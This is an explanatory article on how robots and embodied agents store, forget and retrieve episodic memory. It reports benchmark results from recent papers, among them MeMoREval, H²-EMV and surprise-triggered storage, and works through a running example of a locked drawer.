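# How robots store experience and workflows, and how that memory changes what they do

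## What robot memory is and how it feeds back into action

Robot memory is information that a robot keeps from earlier operation and can retrieve for new tasks. Its oldest form is the map. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) describes a progression from grids that marked occupied floor space to maps that carry object labels, timestamps and traces of past tasks. More recently, language models have become able to search such records. Given an instruction, a model can look up where the robot last saw an object or how an earlier attempt ended, and use that information to help choose the next step. Outdated or mistaken records can influence that choice just as easily, and the robot's resulting actions can then be recorded in memory too.

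*A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) proposes judging a robot's memory by its scope, by how the system updates it, and by whether it changes decisions while the robot is running. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because a robot can log everything without ever using the log to decide what to do.

### The parts of an embodied agent

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world, such as a household robot. Its sensors include cameras, encoders that measure joint angles, and sometimes touch sensors. A planner, usually a language or vision-language model, chooses the next step, often by calling a skill, which is a unit of behaviour such as "open drawer" with inputs and an expected result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, compare this to a coding assistant: the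 model calls a tool instead of producing motor commands itself, a separate robot controller carries out the movement, and the model receives feedback.

Movement can also come from an action policy, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many action policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on networks pretrained on images and text. Planner and policy are roles, and one model can fill both, as the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, did a policy's job by issuing commands for the robot's hand directly from visual observations. It averaged 22.48 percent success across 42 simulated tasks on the RoboDojo benchmark, while the best of the five trained robot policies in the comparison averaged 19.34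 percent. Both figures are low, and the paper points to the delay and expense of running such a model on a robot.

The remaining part is external memory. To show what it is for, this example combines two cases from *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, by Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a set of memory tests in simulated homes. On Monday a user asks a robot to put a spoon away. The planner calls "open top drawer" and the arm pulls, but the drawer stays shut and the controller returns a message that the drawer is locked. The robot puts the spoon in the bottom drawer instead.

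Information about the locked drawer could now be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Adding it there would require further training, which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as resource-intensive and liable to overwrite what the model learned before. The information is certainly in the model's context, the text and images it processes for the present decision. But context has a size limit, and a new task usually begins with a fresh one. One Minecraft run in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) lasted 36,000 steps. Liang and colleagues had to reduce their test histories to text plus a single final image to fit them into context.

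An external store, such as a folder of files or a database, outlasts both the context and the task. Whoever maintains it can correct or delete one entry without changing the model. But the robot has to search the store whenever it needs something, and the search can return irrelevant entries or miss the one it needs. Wang and colleagues define the agent as the model together with its current context, and anything that leaves the context persists only if the memory module has retained it.

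### Episodes, facts and workflows

An episode is one stretch of experience with a start and an end, here the attempt to put the spoon away. Its trajectory is the ordered record of observations, actions and results. Su and colleagues store each episode as an identifier, a time interval, the images, structured data about the agent's state, the actions, and notes on progress towards the goal. A separate index holds short, searchable descriptions that point to the full records, so the agent can find Monday's attempt by place or time and then look at the original images.

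Episodic memory is a collection of records of particular events, with their time, place and outcome. The idea comes from psychology, where Endel Tulving distinguished in 1972 between memory of particular experiences and memory of general facts.

Semantic memory holds those general facts, for example that cutlery in this house belongs in a drawer. An agent can infer them from several episodes. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, a knife and then a spoon are moved into a drawer as corrections. The agent must then put away a fork, which appeared in none of the earlier episodes. If it leaves the fork on the table, it has remembered the two corrections without inferring the general rule.

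A workflow is a reusable sequence of steps for a kind of task, which people may write or a system may derive from past runs. To fetch cutlery, for example, a robot might go to the drawers, open one, take the item and close the drawer. Psychologists call memory for how to do things "procedural", and robotics papers use the term for both workflows and single skills. Many systems also keep spatial memory, which ties objects and events to places.

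The categories are harder to separate in practice. "The top drawer did not open on Monday at ten past nine" records an episode and stays true, while "the top drawer is locked" describes the present and can become false. Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction with a mug that a robot sees in one place and later in another. The first sighting is still a correct record of the past, but it is no longer a correct guide to where the mug is. If the robot stores only "the top drawer is locked", a later reader has no date to show that the claim may be outdated.

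### The memory loop

Memory affects behaviour through a cycle. The robot records what happened during a task and stores some or all of it. When a new task arrives, the robot searches for stored records that seem relevant and adds them to the planner's context or feeds them to the action policy. It then acts and adds the new attempt to the store.

A little notation fixes the idea. Let xₖ be the k-th task, τₖ the trajectory the robot produced on it, yₖ the outcome, and Mₖ the contents of memory afterwards. Then

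Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ ∪ {(xₖ, τₖ, yₖ)}

which means that memory after task k is the earlier memory with one more entry. For the next task the system retrieves a subset of records,

Rₖ₊₁ = Retrieve(xₖ₊₁, Mₖ)

and the next trajectory depends on the new task and on those records:

τₖ₊₁ ~ P_θ(τ | xₖ₊₁, Rₖ₊₁)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", since models and the world both behave with some randomness. θ stands for the model's weights, and it has no task number because the weights do not change from one task to the next. Behaviour can still change because the input changes. For example, adding "top drawer locked" to the input shifts the probabilities of the model's next actions.

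The notation omits that real stores also merge, rewrite and delete entries, and that many agents search memory during a task as well as at its start. Liang and colleagues therefore write the dependence one action at a time, with each action depending on the earlier history, the target task, and what the agent has seen and done so far in the current attempt. More importantly, the trajectory also depends on the actual state of the kitchen, which may no longer match the records in R.

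Experiments show that memory can greatly improve a model's performance while its weights stay fixed. Liang and colleagues gave several models an external memory that tracks where objects are, the order of events, and which scene each thing belongs to. Without any training for the tasks, average success in simulated homes rose by 16.4 percentage points for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an openly available model, and by 23.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, but Su and colleagues' results with GPT-6 Astra suggest that memory doesn't only help weak planners. On tasks in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, the model's mean reward was 0.267 with no persistent memory and 0.440 with their file-based store. These tasks didn't involve a robot, though, and a circuit diagram doesn't change on its own as a robot's surroundings can.

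Training and external memory can also work together. Liang and colleagues trained a smaller model to decide what to write to memory, what to look up and how to act on the result, and it scored 20.6 points higher than the version they started from.

### The locked drawer and the fork

On Tuesday the user asks the same robot for a fork. If the robot has kept Monday's record, it retrieves it, goes straight to the bottom drawer and finds a fork. Without a lasting store, it would pull on the top drawer first and fail again. Avoiding that failure is a small gain here, but a larger one when a failed attempt means a trip to another room or a strained gripper.

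By Thursday someone has unlocked the top drawer and moved all the forks into it. When the user asks for a fork again, the planner retrieves the same record, skips the top drawer, searches the bottom one and reports that there is no fork. Without memory, the robot would have opened the top drawer first and found one. This is called negative transfer, which means that retrieved memory causes the agent to fail at a task it would complete without it. Here the record was accurate when the robot made it and later went out of date, but an attacker could also plant a similar entry on purpose. If the robot then stores "no forks in the kitchen", acting on the outdated record will have added a false one to its memory.

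The robot needed the entry on Tuesday, but forgetting it before Thursday would have prevented that day's failure. Liang and colleagues give a rough measure of how much missing memory matters. They hand-sorted 100 failed runs by two models, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, on existing simulated household benchmarks. In 31 percent of the runs, the agent had failed to record something an interaction revealed, such as a locked cabinet, and in 18 percent it had overlooked a change in its surroundings. Forgotten visual details accounted for another 35 percent, and failure to generalise from experience for 7 percent. These figures show how much good records would help agents with poor memory, but not how often retrieved records cause harm.

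The benchmark that grew out of this analysis covers the two halves of the drawer example separately. In its 263 "interaction failure" episodes, a drawer or container has proved unusable, and trying it again counts as an error. In its 1,052 "dynamic tracking" episodes, an object moves or changes state, and the history given to the agent includes the change. By those definitions, neither group includes Thursday's case, in which someone unlocks the drawer while the robot is elsewhere. An agent that never rechecks a failed drawer could score well on the first group and still fail to get the user a fork in Thursday's case.

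### Four kinds of test bed

Researchers study such cases in text simulators, in 3D simulators, on recorded data and on physical robots. According to *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), cheaper and more repeatable options allow shallower interaction and give results that are less valid outside the test.

A text simulator describes the world in sentences and accepts typed commands. The best-known household example is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). It takes scenes and tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark in a 3D household simulator, and adds a matching text game for each scene. Its six types of task include putting an object somewhere, heating an object before putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. It has 3,553 training tasks and 274 test tasks, and 134 of the test tasks are in rooms absent from training. A typical game lists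 the furniture in view and sets a goal such as putting a pillow in an armchair. The version in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the agent ten skills, including "go to", "take", "open" and "heat".

Text games run quickly and need no image recognition, so they suit questions about planning, such as whether the agent retrieves the right record and whether its next command changes. They leave out most physical properties of objects. For example, ALFWorld's text version lets an agent put a large pot into a microwave too small for it. When a command fails, the game replies only "Nothing happens", and Shridhar and colleagues observed that a fully deterministic agent then tends to repeat the same mistake.

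The ALFWorld paper also reports how much success carries over from text to 3D. In unfamiliar rooms, an agent trained on all six task types in text completed 35 percent of tasks in the text game. In the 3D version, it completed 26 percent with perfect object recognition and the ability to teleport, and 10 percent with a trained object detector and a route planner. The agent is weak by present standards, but the gap still matters for reading newer results because researchers often run only the text half of ALFWorld, which doesn't test seeing or gripping.

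A 3D simulator renders camera images and models at least some of the physics, so researchers can use it to test whether an agent recognises the drawer as the one in its record. It can also restore exactly the same starting state as often as needed. When Wang and colleagues test longer histories, they restore the state before each action request so that one attempt cannot affect the next. Researchers can also run a task from the same state with and without a given record, which is the direct way to detect negative transfer. But simulated perception is often less noisy than real perception. In Wang and colleagues' test, object detections come from the simulator's own data, limited to objects the robot has observed.

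Recorded data, such as logs and videos of earlier robot runs, take even fewer resources to use. Researchers can use them to test whether a memory system finds the right moment or answers a question about it, but not to learn what would have followed from a different action, because a recording does not react. SIMPLER, a study cited by Gao and colleagues, compared six trained versions of control policies for a Google robot over three categories of task. Accuracy at predicting recorded actions correlated only weakly with success on the real robot (r = 0.308), while success in a simulator that visually matched the real scene correlated strongly (r = 0.924). These results apply only to the policies and tasks in that study.

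Physical robots have to deal with slipping grippers, delayed sensor readings and drawers that jam without being locked. Testing them is also slow, because the scene has to be reset after every attempt. Automation helps. In AutoEval, a system described by Gao and colleagues, one robot cell ran about 850 drawer-task episodes a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. But a successful short trial does not show that a robot will work reliably over weeks, the period over which household records go out of date. Wang and colleagues tested their memory designs on 53 simulated tasks and in two demonstrations on a physical robot. The demonstrations show that the procedure runs on real hardware, but two are too few to estimate a success rate.

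## Recording episodes: what a robot keeps and what it forgets

When a robot pulls on a locked drawer, it has camera images of the attempt, joint readings, the command it sent and the controller's error message. Keeping all such data would eventually fill any disk, and the store would become slow to search long before that. Designers therefore have to decide what form the records take, when to write them and when to delete them, before anyone knows what users will ask of the robot.

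### Forms of record

An image frame preserves how a kitchen looked, including details that nobody has asked about yet, such as the pattern on a mug beside the sink. A model can examine the frame later to answer a specific question. But images take up a lot of the model's context, and a still picture of a closed drawer doesn't show that the robot pulled on it.

A caption is a description that a vision-language model writes from a frame or a short clip. Captions are easy to search by keyword or meaning. ReMEmbR, a navigation system described by Gao and colleagues, generates them at intervals and stores each one with the robot's position and the time. However, details that the model omits or gets wrong can't be recovered from the captions. When a user asked for a soda machine, ReMEmbR led the robot to a water fountain because the model had labelled the fountain a "silver machine" in a caption.

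A scene graph represents objects as nodes, usually with 3D positions, and relations between them as links, such as "spoon in bottom drawer". A planner can look up where to go instead of inferring it from images. Most scene graphs omit what objects look like, and a graph of the present state doesn't show how the scene came to be that way.

An event log lists actions, results and messages in order, for example "09:10, open top drawer, failed, locked". It is compact and exact about what the robot did, but covers only the kinds of event the robot's software can label. The order matters too. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory for agents that handle images as well as text, points out that explicit links in time preserve how one event depended on another, which is hard to recover from a loose collection of captions.

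Learned vectors are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from what the robot sees. NativeMEM, one of the systems that Qin and colleagues survey, compresses each past frame from each camera into a single vector for its action policy. The vector is very compact, but a person can't read it or correct one wrong detail in it.

### Comparing the forms in MeMoREval

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, MeMoREval, to compare text, captions, frames and scene graphs while holding the rest of the agent fixed. In each of its 53 tasks, a simulated robot first follows a scripted tour of an office, studio, home or clinic. Along the way it might see a mug go into a cabinet, or hear a user say which mug is theirs. The memory module records all this without knowing what the requests will be. The agent then starts with an empty context and must answer a question, carry out an errand, or both.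 It submits its whole plan for an errand in advance and receives no new images, so it can't make up for a missing record by searching the rooms again.

Every version of the memory includes the same text, built from user messages, skill results, and the detected objects with their positions in or on other things. This text leaves out colour and texture. The versions differ in what else they store. Each row of the table averages 795 runs with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, covering five ways of organising the store and three repeats.

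| Stored in memory | Tasks solved | Writing cost per 1,000 steps | Reading cost per correct answer | Reading cost per successful errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 39% | $9.30 | $0.031 | $0.055 |
| Text and captions, 64 tokens | 56% | $11.08 | $0.038 | $0.062 |
| Text and captions, 256 tokens | 59% | $11.76 | $0.032 | $0.054 |
| Text and captions, 1,024 tokens | 60% | $12.09 | $0.030 | $0.051 |
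| Text and frames | 70% | $9.30 | $0.026 | $0.047 |
| Text, frames and scene graphs | 75% | $9.30 | $0.028 | $0.049 |

The agent solved 3 of the 53 tasks without any memory, and all 53 when given the relevant facts, written out by hand. The costs cover running the models but not disk space.

Making the captions sixteen times longer added only four percentage points, while keeping the frames added another ten. Wang and colleagues attribute this to captions fixing an interpretation before the request arrives, which frames leave open. The results by category fit this explanation. Frames beat the longest captions by 18 points on tasks that depend on an object's colour or pattern (95 percent interval 8.7 to 27.3). Scene graphs added 9.7 points on spatial layout (2.4 to 16.4). They also added 16.7 points on recalling which way of doing an action had worked, but that category has only four tasks,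 and the interval runs from −3.3 to 36.7. Scene graphs had no measurable effect on counting objects across rooms. Storing frames also takes less computation than writing captions, since no model has to describe them.

The ranking depends partly on the model that reads the memory. In a smaller test with one repeat, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored 36 percent with text alone, 39 percent with the longest captions and 55 percent with frames. GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 45 percent with the longest captions and 41 percent with frames. All three models did best with frames and scene graphs together.

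Keeping every frame is hard to sustain over months, so Wang and colleagues also let the model that writes the memory choose which frames to keep. The model saw only the text observations, not the images. It kept between 8 and 55 percent of frames, depending on how the store was organised, and success fell every time. It fell by 4 points with the store that kept 49 percent of frames and by 17 points with the one that kept 8 percent.

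Longer histories caused a different kind of loss. When the researchers joined the experience from 10 or 11 tasks into one history, success with frames fell from 68 to 28 percent for a store kept as a running transcript. All the frames were still on disk, but the transcript had outgrown the 20,000 characters the agent could read at once, and the cut text included the step numbers it needed to request older frames. With a store organised as named pages, like a wiki, success went from 63 to 64 percent.

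### Scene graphs built from images

Like its object detections, MeMoREval's scene graphs come from the simulator, so the five points they added show how much a nearly perfect graph helps. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested graphs that a vision-language model built from images of simulated houses. The model found only 24.1 percent of the visible object types and 1.1 percent of the relations between objects. Its room labels switched 13.6 times per episode, although the robot changed rooms only about twice. The graphs listed object types but did not distinguish individual objects, so they were nearly useless for counting.

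Even these poor graphs helped a model trained to use them. It answered 64.8 percent of questions correctly with no memory, 71.4 percent with the original graphs and 75.9 percent after the researchers improved image resolution, prompting, object labels and room boundaries. With perfect graphs from the simulator, it answered 83.4 percent correctly. One of the improvements, removing unreliable object labels, made the graphs more accurate overall but slightly reduced the share of questions that fixed rules could answer from the graph alone, because some questions were about the deleted objects.

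On recorded video of real rooms, adding a scene graph lowered the model's score from 47.3 with the frames alone to 44.0. A graph of an entirely different room gave 43.8, so the extra text may have hurt the score as much as any mistakes in it. The test used one graph builder and one answering model, without the later improvements to labels and room boundaries, but it is still a reason not to assume that MeMoREval's result for scene graphs applies to a physical robot.

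### When to write

Recording at every step is the simplest policy, but it fills the memory with near-copies. Of the 27 memory systems that Qin and colleagues tabulate, 12 record at every step, 10 record when an event occurs, and 5 record at the end of an episode. All 5 in the last group keep their memory for later episodes, but only 4 of the other 22 do. Waiting until the end lets a system record how the attempt turned out, but leaves it with no record of the attempt to use while the attempt is under way.

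Physical interaction is a natural time for a robot to update its memory, because it reveals things that looking can't. *MessyMem* (Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model reviews a series of frames after each manipulation and updates the object's entry in a scene graph. The model needs several frames because a drawer can look the same afterward whether the gripper missed the handle or the drawer was locked. The system also saves the frames from before and after the action, plus the most informative one in between. New findings overwrite old properties in the graph, but the saved frames remain as a history.

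The researchers tested each part in a 3D simulator, with 50 trials per version. In one scenario, the robot had to find a banana and then ketchup in three cabinets, one of them locked. The full system made 99 percent of the possible progress. Removing the frames lowered that to 88 percent, and removing the interaction notes instead lowered it to 43 percent. In another scenario, the robot had to pick the accessible one of two ketchup bottles, and removing the frames cut progress from 84 to 58 percent.

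The first scenario seems to conflict with MeMoREval, where frames were so valuable, because the text in the two studies held different information. MeMoREval's text included the result of every skill in every version, so the frames only had to show what things looked like. In MessyMem, removing the notes removed the fact that the cabinet was locked.

A system can also write to memory only when something outside the robot changes. The method in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) keeps a frame if the scene has changed since the last kept frame, or if the robot has gripped or released something. If the arm moves away and returns to the same position with the scene unchanged, the method reduces the frames in between to one. The paper uses this method to diagnose a fault in action policies and doesn't present it as a general event detector.

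### Writing on surprise

In *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026), a robot stores an episode when it sees something its recent experience did not predict. Change alone would be a crude test for what to store, since leaves moving in the wind change every image. The paper takes the idea of using prediction errors from research on human memory, which links them to the points where people divide experience into events.

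The system begins with V-JEPA-2, a network that learned from large amounts of video by predicting hidden parts of clips. The network converts the latest 64 frames into one vector z of D = 1,024 numbers, called features. Random movement such as rustling leaves affects these features much less than it affects raw pixels. The system then fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to each feature over the previous W = 64 vectors, which gives each feature a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together, the curves form a prediction, p, of the next vector.

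When the new vector arrives, the system can update the prediction and ask how far it moved. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For these Gaussians, Gorlo and colleagues derive the approximation

D_KL(pₜ₊₁ ‖ pₜ) ≈ (1 / 2W²) Σ (z − μ)² / σ²

where the sum runs over all the features. A frame causes a large change if its features lie many standard deviations from their recent means. The derivation leaves out changes in σ, which can be of similar size, so the formula is a better guide to which frames are surprising than to the exact divergence. In practice the system uses a related score that is less sensitive to extreme values:

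s = (1 / D) Σ |z − μ| / σ

This is the average distance from the prediction, in standard deviations.

The last step is a threshold. The system takes the median of the scores and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. It then sets

threshold = median + 1.4826 × MAD

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. A frame triggers storage only if its score is both above the threshold and a local peak.

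Suppose five frames in a row have scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 2.4 and 1.6. The median is 1.1. The distances from it are 0.1, 0, 0.2, 1.3 and 0.5, and their median, the MAD, is 0.2. The threshold is 1.1 + 1.4826 × 0.2, or about 1.40. The fourth and fifth frames both exceed it, but only the fourth is a peak, so the system stores one episode. If the fourth score had been 24 instead of 2.4, the threshold would still be 1.40. A threshold of the mean plus one standard deviation would have risen from about 2.0 to 14.9, and the system could then have missed the next moderately surprising event.

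For each peak in surprise, the system stores eight frames with the time, the robot's position and embeddings for searching. Gorlo and colleagues added these episodes to DAAAM, a memory based on a scene graph that changes over time, and tested the combination on seven sequences recorded by a robot outdoors and in buildings. The system stored about 1.28 episodes a minute, or 1.7 percent of all frames. Accuracy on questions about the recordings rose from 71.1 to 79.6 percent. Storing the same number of episodes at fixed intervals or at random gave 76.1 percent, so 5 points of the gain came from having some images and 3.5 points came from choosing them by surprise.

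The choice of episodes mattered more for questions about when something happened. Storing surprising episodes cut the average error from 1.79 minutes, with no stored episodes, to 1.51, but storing evenly spaced ones raised it to 1.94 and random ones to 1.97. Redundant images apparently made it harder for the model to find the right moment. The extra episodes also increased token use by 13 percent.

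Surprise is still an imperfect guide to what will be useful later. A robot that puts down a user's keys in the usual way may detect nothing surprising, yet the user may ask about them an hour later. Gorlo and colleagues also note the opposite problem, that an unusual object will keep triggering storage if it keeps reappearing. Their method was the best of those compared at finding event boundaries in general video, but it did much worse on Olympic sports footage, where the boundaries included the change from running to jumping. The steps of a household task may be just as hard to detect this way, because a robot can move smoothly from one to the next.

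### Forgetting in H²-EMV

Recording selectively slows the growth of a robot's memory but doesn't stop it. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) describes H²-EMV, a system from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that helps a robot answer questions about its past, such as where it put someone's keys. The system deletes old records and learns from its user which ones to keep.

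The system arranges experience in a history tree. The lowest level holds snapshots of what the robot perceived, and the levels above summarize events, then goals, then longer periods such as a day. A language model builds the upper levels while the robot works, by deciding whether each new item continues the current group or starts another. In one simulated example, the robot opened a microwave, put a potato in, closed the door, and switched the microwave on and off. The model merged the five actions into "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave". Language models often ignore gaps in time when they group events, so a separate algorithm puts items that are far apart in time into different groups, such as those from before and after a night when the robot was off.

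Each item in the tree has an expiry time:

expiry = end of the event + Δt × γ

Each level of the tree has a default lifetime Δt, for example 15 minutes for a snapshot and one day for a goal. The multiplier γ is 1 up to the level of goals and doubles with each level above that, so broad summaries outlast details. When an item expires, a language model gives it a relevance score α, and the system extends the expiry time by α × Δt. If the new time has also passed, the system deletes the item. The model can also mark an item to keep forever.

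Whether the robot keeps a snapshot depends on both the snapshot's score and when the system checks it. Suppose a snapshot ends at 9:00 and is due to expire at 9:15. If the system checks it at 9:20 and the model gives it a score of 2, it survives until 9:45. If the first check comes at 23:00, it needs a score of about 55 to survive.

After a deletion, the system leaves a placeholder with the time span and a one-line summary. The model that answers questions doesn't receive the summary, but its input does show that something from that period is missing, so it can report that the robot has forgotten something rather than that nothing happened.

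The relevance scores depend on rules in plain language, such as always keeping the time when the robot sees a valuable item. Users add to these rules through conversation. In live use on ARMAR-7, KIT's humanoid robot, a user asked whom the robot had met, and it could recall only "at least one human". The user replied that this would have been important, and the system took that as feedback about what to remember. When asked again later, the robot gave a name, a room and a date. The rules also shape new summaries, but they can't restore what the system has already deleted. People can read and edit the rules, which is useful because the model that updates them can invent or drop rules.

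### What forgetting gained and cost

Bärmann and colleagues tested the system on recordings of simulated household tasks and on 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7. In the first of two rounds, they asked a question after the relevant details had expired. They then gave the system feedback of the form "You should always remember X", whatever it had answered, and in the second round asked about a similar event. The table shows results for simulated histories of five episodes and ARMAR-7 histories of ten. "Offline" systems build the whole tree only when someone asks a question.

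| System | Simulated: correct, round 1 → 2 | Items in tree | Query tokens | ARMAR-7: correct, round 1 → 2 | Items in tree | Query tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H²-EMV | 20% → 34% | 52 | 9,400 | 12% → 20% | 232 | 13,900 |
| H²-EMV without learned rules | 20% → 14% | 44 | 7,900 | 8% → 14% | 206 | 15,000 |
| Online, no forgetting | 48% → 28% | 132 | 9,100 | 36% → 22% | 460 | 9,700 |
| Offline, no forgetting | 58% → 44% | 95 | 14,600 | 32% → 44% | 259 | 18,600 |

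The paper's headline figures, which match the simulated half of this table, are a memory 45 percent smaller, query computing 35 percent lower and accuracy 70 percent higher in the second round. The accuracy figure is H²-EMV's improvement on its own first round, from 20 to 34 percent correct. The other two match a comparison with the offline system that forgets nothing, which was still more accurate, at 44 percent. Compared with the online system without forgetting, H²-EMV's tree was 60 percent smaller, but its queries used slightly more tokens. The saving in computing therefore depends on the comparison with the offline system, which has to build its tree while the user waits.

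The gains on the real robot's recordings were smaller. H²-EMV's tree was 11 percent smaller than the offline system's, and its queries used 25 percent fewer tokens. Its accuracy rose from 12 to 20 percent between rounds, or from 6 to 10 correct answers on 50 pairs of questions. In the detailed results, the offline system without forgetting also rose, from 32 to 44 percent fully correct, although its share of at least partly correct answers fell from 54 to 52 percent. Bärmann and colleagues nevertheless describe H²-EMV as the only system that clearly improved between rounds on these recordings.

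In the first round, H²-EMV gave roughly half as many correct answers as the online system without forgetting on the simulated recordings, and a third as many on ARMAR-7. Some loss was inevitable because the test includes questions about details that have already expired. The test design less easily explains the gap between H²-EMV and the simplest alternative, a plain list of goals with no forgetting. On longer simulated histories of 25 episodes, the list reached 72 percent in the second round, against 20 percent for H²-EMV. The list used 3.6 times as many tokens per query, and its token use would keep growing with the history. The argument for forgetting therefore depends on robots running for much longer than they did in these tests.

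Relevance scores helped little without learned rules. On the five-episode histories, that version went from 20 to 14 percent, while a version that deleted everything on schedule went from 18 to 16. One reason is that the scoring model was instructed to forget any item not covered by a specific rule for keeping it. Without rules from the user, almost nothing qualified, and the low-level details needed to answer every question were gone in both rounds. With learned rules, they were gone for 64 percent of second-round questions. A general-purpose model also has no information about which households care about the time of each visit to the laundry.

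Learned rules did not always help either. On the 25-episode histories, the version without them did slightly better in the second round, with 22 percent correct against 20 percent. On shorter histories, part of the benefit also came from better summaries. When the researchers used the rules only for the summaries, and deleted details on schedule, accuracy still rose from 18 to 26 percent in simulation, but it fell from 18 to 14 percent on the ARMAR-7 recordings.

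The team also ran H²-EMV live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New events took 47 seconds on average to enter the tree, and up to 7.2 minutes when a lot was happening at once. The robot could answer questions without waiting for these updates by using the latest finished version of the tree, which could lack events from the last minute. Most deletion happened at night, when the language model had time to score the day's expired records.

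## Finding past episodes and giving them to the planner

A record can change the robot's next action only if the system finds it and adds it to the planner's input. By the time a user asks for a fork, Monday's note about the locked drawer may be one of thousands. Qin and colleagues sort what systems retrieve into evidence for the current decision, the state of an unfinished task, and earlier results they can reuse instead of recomputing. The drawer note is evidence, but the system has to recognise that it is relevant to a request that mentions neither drawers nor locks.

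### Similarity search

A widely used method compares embeddings. A neural network turns each stored text or image into a list of numbers, such that items with similar meanings get similar lists. When a task arrives, the same network encodes the request as a query q. The system then scores every stored embedding m by its cosine similarity to the query:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The dot product q · m is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system returns the k records with the highest scores, called the "top k".

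Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the network encodes "bring me a fork" as q = (4, 3, 0), and the memory holds three records:

| Stored record | Embedding m | q · m | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday: brought the user a fork from the table | (3, 4, 0) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Monday: put a spoon away; top drawer locked, used the bottom one | (3, 0, 4) | 12 | 0.48 |
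| Monday: watered the plant by the window | (0, 3, 4) | 9 | 0.36 |

All the vectors have length 5, so each score is the dot product divided by 25. With k = 1, the planner receives only Sunday's record and sends the robot to a table that someone has since cleared. The record the planner needs ranks second because cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, not whether one is useful for the other. Setting k = 2 fixes this case. But if the robot had fetched forks from the table five times, those records could fill the top five places, and even k = 5 would miss the drawer note.

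*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduced *MEMENTO*, a household test in which a simulated robot has to act on something a user told it in an earlier episode. The system searches for that episode by comparing the new instruction with old ones from the same house, so what happened during an episode doesn't affect its rank. The search missed the needed episode 13.9 percent of the time when it retrieved three episodes (k = 3), and 3.5 percent of the time when it retrieved five.

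The researchers then tried to improve the search in two ways. A language model either rescored ten candidates before the final selection or reworded the query before the search. With k = 3 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rescoring cut misses to 2.5 percent and raised task success from 79.5 to 84.1 percent. With k = 5 and Qwen-2.5-72b, an openly available model, rescoring cut misses from 3.5 to 2.1 percent, but task success fell from 70.0 to 64.1 percent. Across both models, both improvements and both values of k, success rose in only two of eight comparisons. The paper's likely explanation is that the improved searches also brought in more episodes that resembled the task but didn't help with it.

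### Time, place and links

A system can also search by when or where something happened. ReMEmbR, the navigation system that mistook a water fountain for a soda machine, lets a language model choose between searches by time, position and content. A search for events near the kitchen drawers would return Monday's note whatever its wording, but the model would first have to infer that the drawers are relevant to a request for a fork.

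A system with a graph memory retrieves information by following stored links. *BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that links each room to the objects seen in it, and objects to each other by relations such as "on" and "in". At the start of a task, the system looks up the links for the current room, which might include "spoon in bottom drawer". This gives the planner a place to look without the system having to search whole episodes, but only for relations the system has recorded.

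### Opening a history tree

Some requests have no single matching record. If a user asks what the robot did yesterday, the answer is spread over hundreds of records, none of which resembles the question. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) introduces H-EMV, a search method for such requests. H-EMV is the predecessor of H²-EMV and searches the same kind of history tree.

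At first, the language model sees only the top of the tree, which contains a time range and a one-line summary. It can then open a branch to see the summaries below it, run a similarity search within one branch, or close an irrelevant branch so that it doesn't take up space in the next prompt. It does this by writing short Python commands and reading their output. To find out where the robot put the milk yesterday, it might open yesterday's branch, then the part about the kitchen, then the moment when the robot let go of the carton. If the text there doesn't contain the answer, the model can have a vision-language model examine the stored image.

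Tests of the method used recordings of simulated household tasks, joined into long histories. The table shows the results for histories of 50 episodes, where every system had correct labels for objects and actions.

| Method | Correct answers | At least partly correct | Prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-EMV, no worked examples | 32% | 58% | 4,900 |
| ReMEmbR | 7% | 22% | 12,600 |
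| Whole history as text in one prompt | 24% | 56% | 1,055,000 |

With 100 episodes, the whole history no longer fit into the prompt, but H-EMV still answered 25 percent of questions correctly using about 5,600 tokens. ReMEmbR did badly partly because many questions asked about whole tasks, such as making breakfast, while it tended to retrieve single actions, such as picking up a mug. H-EMV's advantage does not extend to every kind of question. It got only 32 percent of the descriptive questions right on NaVQA, ReMEmbR's own question set, which asks about very specific details.

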